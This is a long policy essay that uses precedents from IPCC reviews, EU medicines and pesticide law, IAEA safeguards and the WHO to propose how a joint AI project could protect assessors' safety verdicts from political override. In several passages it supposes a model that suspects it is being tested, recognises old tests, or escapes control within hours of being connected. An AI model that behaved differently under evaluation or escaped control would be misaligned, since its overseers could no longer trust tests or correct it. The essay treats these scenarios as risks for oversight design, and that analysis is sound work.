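The simplest protection is to finish the text before governments can change it. The assessors would send their signed verdict to every member, and any government that disagreed could attach a reply. The IPCC, by contrast, releases the full report after governments have approved the summary. But governments sometimes catch real mistakes, so they could submit written corrections during a short review, as long as the assessors had the final say on each one.

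A record of changes would help protect that review from pressure. IPCC authors respond in writing to every comment on the early drafts, and the organisation later publishes the responses (IPCC). The final bargaining is less open. Public accounts of the sessions name the countries that speak in the main hall but not those that speak in the small groups, where one author saw delegates try to suppress text that might weaken their position in climate negotiations. A joint AI project should record who asked for each change, including the assessors' own managers, and whether the assessors accepted it.

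The record should start with the first results rather than the first complete draft. In the *Doing Business* case, such a record would have shown that staff reopened China's data after learning its provisional rank. It would not capture an informal spoken hint, or show that an assessor had softened the first draft to avoid an argument.

Signed minority opinions would preserve a warning that most assessors reject. In the example of the five estimates, the assessor who put the risk at 20 per cent could explain why, and the council could judge whether the estimate reflected a new discovery or unusual pessimism. But signing exposes the assessor to anger from their own government. A government could also exploit the system by nominating someone who would always write a minority opinion in favour of proceeding. The treaty could require the council to read such an opinion but prevent it from changing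 the official result.

Fixed answers leave even less room for editing. The assessors could be required to choose one of three: the risk is below the agreed limit, above it, or impossible to determine. In the opening example they would choose the third, and nobody could change it to "we found no loss of control". But the model must also stay disconnected after that answer, or a government could still gain by cutting the tests short.

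Assessors under pressure might choose "cannot be determined" to avoid offending anyone. To discourage this, the form could require them to state the range of their estimates and name the evidence that would settle the question. Governments that want a say in the wording could negotiate the form itself, line by line, before anyone has trained the model.

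## European medicines: scientific opinion, political decision and the duty to give reasons

After the assessors sign a verdict that no government can edit, the council still has to decide how to act on it. One way to restrain the council is a *duty to give reasons*, a legal obligation to explain a decision well enough for a court to review it. European Union medicines law imposes this duty. Under that law, scientists judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and a political body decides whether companies may sell it.

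### From opinion to authorisation

The main rules are in *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004). A company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for permission to sell a medicine throughout the EU. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, whose members are mostly experts nominated by national governments, studies the evidence and adopts an opinion. If the opinion is negative, the company can ask for a re-examination.

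The opinion then goes to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has 15 days to draft a decision. If the draft differs from the opinion, Article 10 requires the Commission to attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences" (as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2008)664*, 2008). The Commission must send the draft to the member states and the company.

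Government delegates vote on the draft in a Standing Committee. Approval takes a *qualified majority* of at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the draft doesn't get this majority, the Commission can take it to an Appeal Committee, where the governments vote again.

| Result in the Appeal Committee | What the Commission does |
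|---|---|
| Qualified majority for the draft | Must adopt it |
| Qualified majority against the draft | May not adopt it |
| Neither, recorded as "no opinion" | May adopt it, but doesn't have to |

The last row matters most for a disputed medicine. Four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population can deny a draft its majority, but they can't block it. The Commission can then decide whether to follow the scientists. Under the EU's reversed voting on budgets, by contrast, a proposal takes effect unless governments vote it down.

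Article 10 puts the duty to explain on the Commission. Governments don't have to give reasons for their votes.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) would replace the 2004 regulation, and the European Parliament (2024) adopted its own version. The Commission proposed to cut its stage of the procedure from 67 days to 46, but kept the sequence of opinion, draft and vote, and the duty to explain differences. These changes would speed up decisions more than alter the balance between scientists and governments.

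### Lecanemab: five months without an override

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, slightly slows early Alzheimer's disease and can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In July 2024 the EMA's committee recommended refusing it. BioPharma Dive reported that the committee was particularly worried by how often these side effects occurred.

The company asked for a re-examination and supplied an analysis that left out patients with two copies of the gene variant ApoE4, who run the highest risk. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease*, 8.9 per cent of the remaining patients on the drug had brain swelling, compared with 12.6 per cent of all treated patients. Among the remaining patients, symptoms worsened over 18 months by 1.22 points on an 18-point scale for those on the drug and 1.75 points for those on a placebo. On 14 November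 a majority of the committee recommended approval for this smaller group, with regular brain scans and controlled access.

The Commission normally has 67 days after a positive opinion to complete the authorisation, as Alzheimer Europe's *European Commission asks the EMA to consider new safety information on lecanemab* (2025) explains. That period would have ended around 20 January 2025, but that month the Commission asked the committee to consider safety information that had appeared since November and to say whether its precautions were clear enough. On 24 February the committee reaffirmed its opinion, this time by consensus, according to a letter from Alzheimer Europe (2025).

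The Standing Committee voted on 21 March without reaching a qualified majority. The Appeal Committee also failed to reach one on 7 April, as Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025) reported, and the decision returned to the Commission. The Commission authorised lecanemab on 15 April, 152 days after the positive opinion, which was more than twice the normal limit.

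Nobody overrode the scientists. The Commission's question about new safety data was reasonable, and the committee answered it within weeks. But the governments that withheld their support in March and April didn't have to produce competing scientific evidence. The minutes quoted in Alzheimer's Disease International's *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (2025) record two votes, on two drafts for the same medicine, but don't give any government's objections. The charity's chief executive, Paola Barbarino, said that many patients' disease might have progressed too far for treatment while they waited.

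Delay kept lecanemab off the market because companies can't sell a new medicine without authorisation. Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, already had a conditional authorisation that the Commission renewed every year, so delay kept it on the market against the scientists' advice. In June 2024 the committee advised against another renewal. Chambers' *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* describes how the Commission asked for a review, the committee confirmed its view in October, and the Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025. The old authorisation stayed valid during those nine months.

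In the opening example, the model stays disconnected until the council approves the connection, so a delay would keep it out of use, as it did with lecanemab. But if the verdict concerned a model already in use, a government could keep it running by asking the assessors another question. To prevent this, the treaty could let the assessors refuse to re-examine a verdict without new evidence, as the EU's food safety rules do, and could allow the council only one request for re-examination. A model that the assessors had found unsafe would be switched off until they replied.

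In a dispute over genetically modified maize, the General Court held in 2013 that the Commission could not "in a dilatory manner, repeatedly request opinions" from the EU's food safety agency while waiting for new data. *Orphacol* (García Molyneux, 2013) quotes the ruling and notes that it concerned a different procedure. Companies have found it harder to get compensation for delay. In *Pharos SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), the Court of Justice rejected a veterinary drug maker's claim over the Commission's inaction after a committee of member states had given no opinion.

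### An open departure from the opinion

The Commission usually follows the EMA committee's opinion on a medicine, and there seems to be no published count of the exceptions. The best-documented is Orphacol, which treats rare liver disorders that can kill infants within months. The French company CTRS applied for authorisation in October 2009. It relied on published studies instead of its own clinical trials, because French hospitals had used the active substance since 1993.

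The EMA's committee recommended approval in December 2010 and again in April 2011. The Commission drafted a refusal, and both the Standing Committee and the Appeal Committee voted against it in the autumn of 2011. Their votes blocked the draft but did not oblige the Commission to draft an approval, and on 25 May 2012 it refused authorisation.

CTRS sued and won, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decision* (2013). The court rejected the Commission's arguments that the hospital preparations didn't count as established medical use and that the company's data should have been complete. Doctors had diagnosed only 90 patients when CTRS applied, and the EMA's committee had concluded that a controlled trial would be unethical because it could expose patients to serious liver damage or death. The Commission had not challenged that conclusion.

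Because the Commission had given written reasons, the judges could test them, and they rejected them. But the company still had to wait after the judgment, as vLex's *Medicines* reported, and received its authorisation only in September 2013, 33 months after the first positive opinion. Some patients needed the drug in the first weeks of life.

### The Pfizer test

The most important judgment on departing from scientific advice concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to people, which could make related antibiotics useless in hospitals.

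The Commission asked the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice. In July 1998 the committee answered that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data didn't justify a ban. A few days later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, and the committee replied only that it contained nothing new. In December the Council, which represents the governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives throughout the EU.

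Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban. The court dismissed the claim in *Pfizer Animal Health* on 11 September 2002. The judges held that the scientific committee could inform the governments' decision but not make it, because "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

The governments could depart from the advice only if they gave specific reasons that addressed the committee's findings and were "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". The court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), adds that the departure had to rest on the protection of health alone. Pfizer had accused the governments of political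 expediency, but the judges found that the governments had met these conditions.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, supports the judgment because it lets politicians choose what risk is acceptable but requires them to base that choice on science that a court can check. His account also shows that the court applied its own test leniently. The Council and Commission argued that a standing committee of government delegates had analysed the rat study, but the court refused to treat that analysis as scientific advice because the delegates were not independent and did not publish their work. It then excused the missing advice because the governments already knew enough from other sources.

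A joint AI project should adopt the court's view of the government delegates. Otherwise, a council that disliked a verdict could have its own officials write a technical reply and present it as a scientific opinion.

The test would also catch some bad arguments for proceeding. In the opening example, a government might respond to the assessors' statement "we cannot show control" by pointing out that a rival is only four months behind. The rival's progress may be relevant to the decision, but it doesn't contradict the assessors. A government that claims the model is safe would have to explain why the thousand trials are good evidence even though the model often suspected it was being tested.

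However, a council could avoid the test by accepting the assessors' estimate and tolerating more risk, which requires no scientific argument. In the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that political institutions have broad discretion to decide how much risk society should accept. It would intervene only if they had made an obvious error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded them. A council that had fixed its risk limit in advance would at least have to explain why it was changing the limit for this model.

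### When judges review the opinion itself

A court can also examine the scientists' reasoning. In *Artegodan*, decided in November 2002, several companies challenged the withdrawal of appetite suppressants such as phentermine. The EMA's committee had accepted the drugs in 1996, with changes to their conditions of use. In 1999 it recommended withdrawing them, mainly because it now expected obesity drugs to work over the long term. It had no new data showing that these drugs were more dangerous or less effective than before.

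The Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals. It said judges could not replace the committee's medical judgment with their own, but could check whether the committee had given reasons for its opinion and linked the evidence to its conclusions in a way readers could follow. The committee also had to explain any serious disagreement with the companies' evidence, especially when the science was uncertain.

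This part of the judgment has limited authority. The Court of First Instance also found that the Commission lacked the power to order the withdrawals, and in 2003 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the result on that ground alone.

Judicial review of the link between evidence and conclusion would suit an alignment verdict. Judges can't tell whether a model will escape, but they can check whether a report explains why a thousand clean trials still led to the conclusion "we cannot show control". The court also objected to stricter criteria without new data, which would be a poor rule for AI. Assessors may discover that models recognise an old test, which undermines every earlier pass on it even if no model has misbehaved since. A treaty should count such a discovery as new evidence.

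Companies can also challenge the impartiality of the experts behind an opinion. In *D and A Pharma*, the Commission had refused to authorise a treatment for alcohol dependence after a negative scientific opinion. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the EMA's committee had consulted an expert with an interest in a rival product. The company didn't have to prove that the expert was biased, only that the procedure lacked enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about impartiality.

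Rulings on competing interests can affect other assessments. Pink Sheet's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reported that one such ruling had led to the annulment of an advisory group's work on lecanemab, for reasons unrelated to the drug.

A strict rule on impartiality would protect a joint AI project from assessors on loan from a government that had already promised the model to its industry. It would also give governments a new way to attack an unwelcome verdict, because most experts in frontier AI have worked for a company that builds it. The project could require governments to raise any objection to an assessor before testing begins, when nobody knows the result. If a conflict of interest came to light later, the other assessors could review the work and issue a new verdict while the model stayed on hold.

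### Overrides towards risk

The governments in Pfizer were more cautious than their scientists, so they could invoke the *precautionary principle*, under which EU institutions may act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. A council that connects an AI model against its assessors' advice is less cautious than they are, so it can't rely on the principle.

A recent pesticide case comes closer to that situation. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, had found that cypermethrin posed a high risk to honeybees, other insects and aquatic life. The Commission and member states renewed the pesticide's approval in 2021 anyway, with conditions meant to reduce the harm. The campaign group PAN Europe asked the Commission to review the renewal, and went to court when the Commission refused.

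It lost at first. The General Court held in February 2024 that EFSA's concerns did not prevent approval with protective conditions. Those conditions had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level "actually and not theoretically", according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the General Court thought they did. The Court of Justice disagreed on 18 December 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly Case Law Digest*, 2026). According to PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*, the judges found that the Commission lacked a complete risk assessment and had relied on unrealistic protective measures that EFSA had never validated.

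PAN Europe won the case and wants the pesticide banned, so it may read the judgment broadly, but the point about validation is still useful. A government that wanted to connect the model in the opening example would probably propose extra monitoring. If the assessors had never tested that monitoring, the council would only be hoping that it worked. The treaty should require the council to send any new safeguard back to the assessors before counting it as a reason to proceed.

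There is also a mathematical reason to demand more justification for an override towards risk. State B in the earlier example would proceed at any risk below about 3.9 per cent. Suppose the assessors put the risk at 12 per cent, while equally qualified outside experts put it at 1 per cent. If B trusts both groups equally, it should use the average, 6.5 per cent, and not proceed. To justify proceeding, it would have to give the outside experts about 74 per cent of the weight, since 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 12 is just under 3.9.

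If the estimates were reversed, with the assessors putting the risk at 1 per cent and the outside experts at 12 per cent, B would need to give the outsiders only a little over 26 per cent of the weight to justify stopping. Because the risk limit is low, evidence only as good as the assessors' is therefore enough to justify an override towards caution, but not one towards risk.

A stricter test can also do harm, because caution is not always safer. The Commission was being cautious when it refused Orphacol to children with a fatal disease. In a race, a government could argue that stopping would let a more reckless rival win. Under the earlier formula, B's limit would rise above 6.5 per cent if waiting carried more than about a 2.7 per cent chance of an equal catastrophe that proceeding would prevent. Equally credible evidence would then be enough to proceed.

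A stricter test is still needed, but that argument changes what it should cover. A council that wants to proceed because of a rival should have to support its estimate of the rival's danger with evidence as good as the assessors', and show that proceeding would reduce that danger.

### What the duty needs in order to work

A duty to give reasons can't restrain anyone if no court can hear a complaint. EU governments accepted the Court of Justice's jurisdiction by treaty, so they can't opt out when they expect to lose a case. A joint AI project would have no such court unless its founders created one or gave the role to an existing court. The judges would need security clearances, technical advisers and the same security of tenure as the assessors.

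Somebody must also be entitled to sue. Companies can readily challenge refusals to authorise their own medicines under EU law. But the EU courts have turned away private individuals who challenged the authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines, because the decisions did not concern them directly and individually. The General Court also dismissed a case brought by an association of mothers whose children took Translarna. Chambers concludes that groups with diffuse or collective interests remain largely excluded.

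Rules like these on who may sue would help those who want an AI model to proceed. If the council stopped a model, the company that built it would have a commercial interest in suing and the money for lawyers. If the council overrode a negative verdict, nearly everyone would be at risk, and the decision would not single anyone out. PAN Europe could bring the cypermethrin case only because EU environmental law gives qualifying groups a right to request a review and to sue if the Commission refuses. A project treaty could give a similar right to every member state and to the assessors, since the member states might all want the same model and so have no reason to sue.

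The person entitled to sue must then be able to see the reasons. In a secret project the council might classify them, especially if they relied on intelligence about a rival. A treaty could give the full reasons to the judges, the assessors and every member government, and give the public a summary without the intelligence. Court review can also be slow, even without military secrets. The environmental law group ClientEarth went to court in August 2021 over the Commission's refusal of its request about two pesticide substances, including cypermethrin. The court suspended the case to await parallel proceedings and held no hearing until July 2025.

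The council should also have to finish writing its reasons before the decision takes effect. In Alpharma the court judged the governments' assessment by what they knew, or should have known, when they adopted the ban. If the council could write its reasons afterwards, it could choose whichever argument had turned out best.

Time would be the hardest condition to meet.

| Case | Time from decision to judgment | Meanwhile |
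|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 3 years 9 months | The ban applied |
| Orphacol | 13 months, with priority treatment | The EU-wide refusal stood |
| Cypermethrin | About 4 years | The approval stood |

Bringing a case doesn't automatically suspend an EU decision. Pfizer asked for a suspension in 1999, but the court's president refused, so the cautious policy stayed in force while the judges deliberated. The same rule kept the risky policy on cypermethrin in force, and that policy didn't end immediately even when the challengers won. PAN Europe complained in *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* that the Commission had responded to the judgment by starting another lengthy procedure instead of withdrawing the approval.

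An AI system could escape control within hours of being connected, so a judgment a year later could establish who was wrong but would come too late to prevent the escape. To be useful, a complaint against an override would have to suspend the connection automatically, and the judges would have to rule within weeks, which they could do if they reviewed only the council's reasons and didn't repeat the assessors' work. Automatic suspension would let a single member delay a safe model by complaining, so the judges would need the power to dismiss a baseless complaint within a few days.

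Governments could write a court, a right to sue and limited disclosure into a treaty without slowing the project much. They would find it harder to accept a suspension while a rival caught up, and a government that expected to want an override would have the most reason to reject a suspension clause. Without that clause, the duty to give reasons would still produce a written record that other members could use against the governments responsible, but it would not keep the model disconnected.

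## Nuclear safeguards: from inspectors' findings to the Security Council

A duty to give reasons works only where a court can enforce it, and governments rarely let courts review what they do about nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report that a state has hidden nuclear material. The Agency's Board of Governors, a political body of 35 member states, then decides whether the state has broken its obligations. The UN Security Council, where five states hold vetoes, is mostly responsible for deciding penalties.

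### From the inspector to the Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, the accounting rules and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the agency's staff to take instructions from governments. Under Article XII.C, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a state has not complied, it must inform the Security Council.

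*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) describes a much less automatic process. Inspectors first ask the plant's operators or national officials about a discrepancy, which often has an innocent explanation. Analysts compare the inspection results with satellite images, scientific papers and intelligence from member states. The head of the safeguards department decides whether to alert the Director General, who may approach the government privately before telling the Board.

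This discretion can help a weak signal get reported. Early in the North Korean case, the amount of nuclear material inspectors found differed from the declared amount by 60 grams. The department normally ignored differences of less than 100 grams. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted to report it anyway because North Korea had been evasive, and after considerable debate the staff told the Director General, which a fixed threshold would have prevented.

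The agreements that individual states sign with the IAEA are looser than its Statute. Under Article 19 of the standard agreement, the Board may report a state if inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, even if they have not proved that anyone is building a bomb. Under a similar rule, a council could act on the verdict in the opening example, "we cannot show control". But the wording in Article 19 is "may", so a council could also accept the verdict and do nothing.

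### Who uses the word "non-compliance"

Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. This caused little trouble until 2003, when a dispute over Iran made it matter who used the term.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. In February 2003 Iran admitted that Natanz was a plant for enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, bomb material. The United States wanted the Board to send the case to the Security Council quickly, and pressed the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to write "non-compliance" in his first report. Heinonen told Findlay that other governments pressed the Agency's secretariat to leave the term out.

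ElBaradei wrote of "failures" in June 2003 and "breaches" in November. His lawyers had advised that "breach" and "non-compliance" meant the same thing and that he could use either. But their political effects differed, because the United States could have used "non-compliance" to demand an immediate report to the Security Council. ElBaradei said he had avoided that term so as not to prejudice the Board.

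Australia objected that he had let politics into a technical report. Findlay argues the opposite, that the secretariat should describe what it has found and leave governments to make the accusation. The secretariat has mostly done this since 2003. The facts in its Iran reports survived the dispute. The November 2003 report included a 14-page technical chronology of Iran's actions, and the Board made the reports public, so nobody could easily soften them later.

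However, ElBaradei did more than describe the facts. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's representative on the Board, recalled that in 2005 ElBaradei was open about wanting to save member states from a step he opposed. Jenkins said he also argued privately against a finding of non-compliance. No government had told him to do this. An assessor can be independent of governments and still choose words to steer them towards a decision.

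ElBaradei had a serious reason for concern. On 7 March 2003, he had reported to the Security Council that there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq and that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. He had asked colleagues for a less sensational way to describe the documents, but the milder wording still made clear that they were fakes. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq thirteen days later, and American investigators afterwards confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

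The invading governments didn't need to change the inspectors' finding, because they were prepared to go to war without the Council's approval. In a joint AI project, a host that controlled the computers could similarly connect the model while the council had an accurate negative verdict in front of it.

### Were similar cases treated alike?

The table compares five cases from 1993 to 2006, using Findlay's account.

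| Case | Secretariat's wording | Board's decision | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Non-compliance | Non-compliance, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions | Within a week |
| Libya, 2004 | Breach | Non-compliance | For information only |
| South Korea, 2004 | Failures, "serious concern" | No finding | None |
| Egypt, 2005 | Repeated failures, "matter of concern" | No finding | None |
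| Iran, 2005–06 | Breaches | Non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions | After four months |

North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992, and inspectors soon found that its plutonium didn't match the declaration. In February 1993 IAEA staff showed the Board American satellite images of a trench leading from a laboratory to a suspected waste tank, the first time they had shown it such intelligence. The Board demanded access to two sites, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the NPT. The Director General, Hans Blix, reported non-compliance on 31 March, and the Board agreed the next day.

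The Security Council then took more than a month to adopt a resolution. Because of Chinese opposition, it only "called upon" North Korea to comply. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers four years earlier. Inspectors also learned of undeclared work on separating plutonium in the early 1980s and an enrichment experiment that had begun in 1979. South Korea said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. The Board shared ElBaradei's "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign of continuing experiments.

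Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department at the time, thinks the Board's decision not to find South Korea in non-compliance was at least partly political. South Korea had refused the Agency's requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003, and had earlier denied separating plutonium. It was also an American ally, and it reportedly lobbied hard in Washington against a report to the Council. Some US officials didn't want South Korea treated like Iran. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, suggested reporting it anyway, though others suspected he wanted to make reporting Iran easier.

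The defence for treating South Korea differently from Iran is that its violations were much smaller and it helped to correct them. The IAEA's planning figure for the amount of highly enriched uranium needed for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, at least 125,000 times what the South Korean scientists had produced. Iran had hidden an entire enrichment plant, and its cooperation afterwards was inconsistent. By 2007, inspectors had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

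These differences justify a milder response to South Korea, but they don't show that it had complied. The Board could have separated the finding from the response, as it did with Libya in March 2004. It found Libya in non-compliance, praised its decision to give up a secret weapons programme, and sent the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". It could have recorded the South Korean and Egyptian violations in the same way, and Findlay recommends this for every case. If the finding and the response are decided together, members will argue about the facts in order to avoid the consequences. A joint AI project should therefore also record every breach of a model's agreed limits, however small, and let the council decide separately whether to do more than record it.

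The Board took much longer to decide on Iran than on North Korea. ElBaradei submitted his first written report in June 2003, but the Board made no finding until September 2005. In the meantime, Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. In November 2004 Iran agreed to suspend all its enrichment-related work in return for their promise not to support a report to the Council. That arrangement collapsed in August 2005. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, which first imposed sanctions that December.

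Goldschmidt argues in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an essay for the Arms Control Association, that "three crucial years" were lost waiting for a binding resolution and that the situation had become practically irreversible. The negotiations did slow Iran down for a time, but the Board could have recorded the violations in 2003 and still postponed any penalty while the talks continued.

In 2011 the secretariat concluded that a building in Syria, which Israel had bombed in 2007, was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Syria had denied this and limited the inspectors' access. The Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Governments on the Board thus accepted a probable conclusion as grounds for finding non-compliance, although support for such resolutions had fallen with each major case. Findlay sees the decline as a sign that the Board was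 becoming more political. The increasingly ambiguous evidence may also have made some members hesitate.

### Iran since June 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, for a full account of the unresolved questions about Iran. His 22-page report, delivered on 31 May 2025, described undeclared nuclear material and activities at four sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). Grossi could not rule out that some of this material was still unaccounted for, and he could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

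On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had sponsored the resolution, and in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) they said that the Board had deliberated for years before making the finding. The sponsors chose to delay reporting it to the Security Council. The United States and Iran were holding nuclear talks at the time.

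Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. Grossi withdrew his inspectors at the end of the month. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused him of facilitating the resolution and the bombing.

The timing doesn't prove that the finding caused the attack, since an operation on this scale must have taken far longer than a day to prepare. Grossi's report didn't say that Iran was building a bomb, and he told CNN during the attacks that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. But the finding may have made the attack easier to justify, and from Iran's point of view the inspectors had helped its enemies. Alvira argues in *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* that attacks on the IAEA's technical integrity damage its credibility and make it harder for Iran to regain trust.

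Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025, although Grossi insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. A foreign ministry spokesman said in ABNA's *Grossi* that every inspection request now had to go through Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked. On 20 November the Board demanded regular reports on Iran's enriched uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The Iranian news site Tabnak published this chronology in what it presented as the text of Grossi's latest report.

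A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's mission called the decision "a political resolution", The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Russia and China can veto any new penalties, and *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, did not expect them to support any. Older UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025 through a separate process.

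Meanwhile the evidence had become much worse. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That uranium contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the Agency's planning figure if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran has verified where it is now. In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi said the Agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. His statement reflects missing evidence and does not show that Iran has diverted any material.

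Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the preceding months. They still didn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on the day of the Board's 2025 vote. They had planned to go there the next day, but the bombing prevented it, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). In mid-November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

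Iran must account for its nuclear material, but it has reason to fear that disclosing the locations could expose them to attack. Members of a joint AI project might hesitate for a similar reason to tell assessors where they keep copies of a model or how an intruder might reach them. The treaty could forbid members to use such information for anything except the safety assessment. It should also require the project to store encrypted copies of the test logs in several countries before the verdict, since a later dispute or attack could cut the assessors off from evidence they need for their next verdict.

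### Automatic consequences

Governments have rarely changed the secretariat's facts in these cases. They have had much more success in disputing what to call those facts, postponing a decision or blocking a penalty. The secretariat has also discovered violations late. By 2015 it had detected only one of the major cases by itself, North Korea's, and it had missed Iraq's weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991. Better rules for the Board would not have helped with violations that inspectors had not found. Where they had found violations, *Safeguards Noncompliance* (Goldschmidt, 2010) calls the response the weakest link in the system.

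In 2006 Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, without naming any country. If the IAEA later found a state in non-compliance, the resolution would automatically authorise three steps, including wider powers for inspectors and a suspension of the most sensitive work, such as uranium enrichment. Goldschmidt (2008) added a model agreement that would give inspectors these powers temporarily. As with aviation standards, the rules would be set before governments knew whose allies they would affect.

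The Board would still decide whether a state was in non-compliance, so a majority could prevent the automatic steps by making no finding. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Goldschmidt tried to prevent this by proposing that any secretariat report about a particular state should count as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly said otherwise. The Board would then have to send the case to the Security Council. He also wanted the Board to correct the record on South Korea and Egypt by reporting their old violations for information.

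Findlay objects that real cases are too varied for such a rule. Some violations are honest mistakes, and a government may cooperate more readily if the Board gives it time. The Director General could also avoid the rule by writing that a report did not concern non-compliance, which would leave the system largely unchanged.

The 2003 dispute over Iran suggests a more serious problem with automatic consequences. ElBaradei avoided one word because governments might treat it as a trigger for action. If that word had legally triggered a suspension of enrichment, both Iran and the United States would have had even more reason to pressure him. An automatic consequence takes power from the political body but moves some of the political pressure to the people who write the finding, which makes the protections for tenure, funding and wording more important.

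Automatic consequences might also have prevented the Board from finding Iran non-compliant in 2005. Under the first European draft, the Board would have reported Iran to the Security Council immediately. China and Russia objected, and the sponsors removed that step before the vote. The Board then adopted the finding with only one vote against. Some of the 12 governments that abstained might have voted no if the finding had automatically led to penalties.

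The Security Council has not adopted Goldschmidt's general resolution. Any permanent member could veto it so as to remain free to protect an ally from penalties later. Once adopted, though, the resolution and its penalties would be hard to remove, because any permanent member could veto a repeal.

A joint AI project could avoid some of these difficulties by making the automatic steps modest and reversible. If assessors reported that they could not verify control, the model would stay disconnected and the assessors would immediately get more computing time and wider access to its logs. This resembles Goldschmidt's proposal for temporary inspection powers, and the extra access might settle the question. Expelling a member or cutting off its share of the project would still require a vote. A mistaken finding would then delay the project by some weeks, so governments would have less reason to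 fight over the finding's wording, although a government in a race might still fight to avoid the delay.

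## Verdicts in an emergency: the World Health Organization

The IAEA's Board took more than two years to decide what to call Iran's violations. If an AI model already connected to the project's research computers began to behave dangerously, its assessors might have only hours to reach a verdict and would lack much of the evidence. Public health officials face a similar problem with a new disease, because it spreads while they wait for better evidence.

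The World Health Organization (WHO) raises its formal alarm by declaring a *public health emergency of international concern*. It has made nine such declarations since 2009. Reviewers found that at least two came too late, and critics called the first an overreaction.

### One official decides

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, set out who declares an emergency. To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response (Hemmat et al., 2025).

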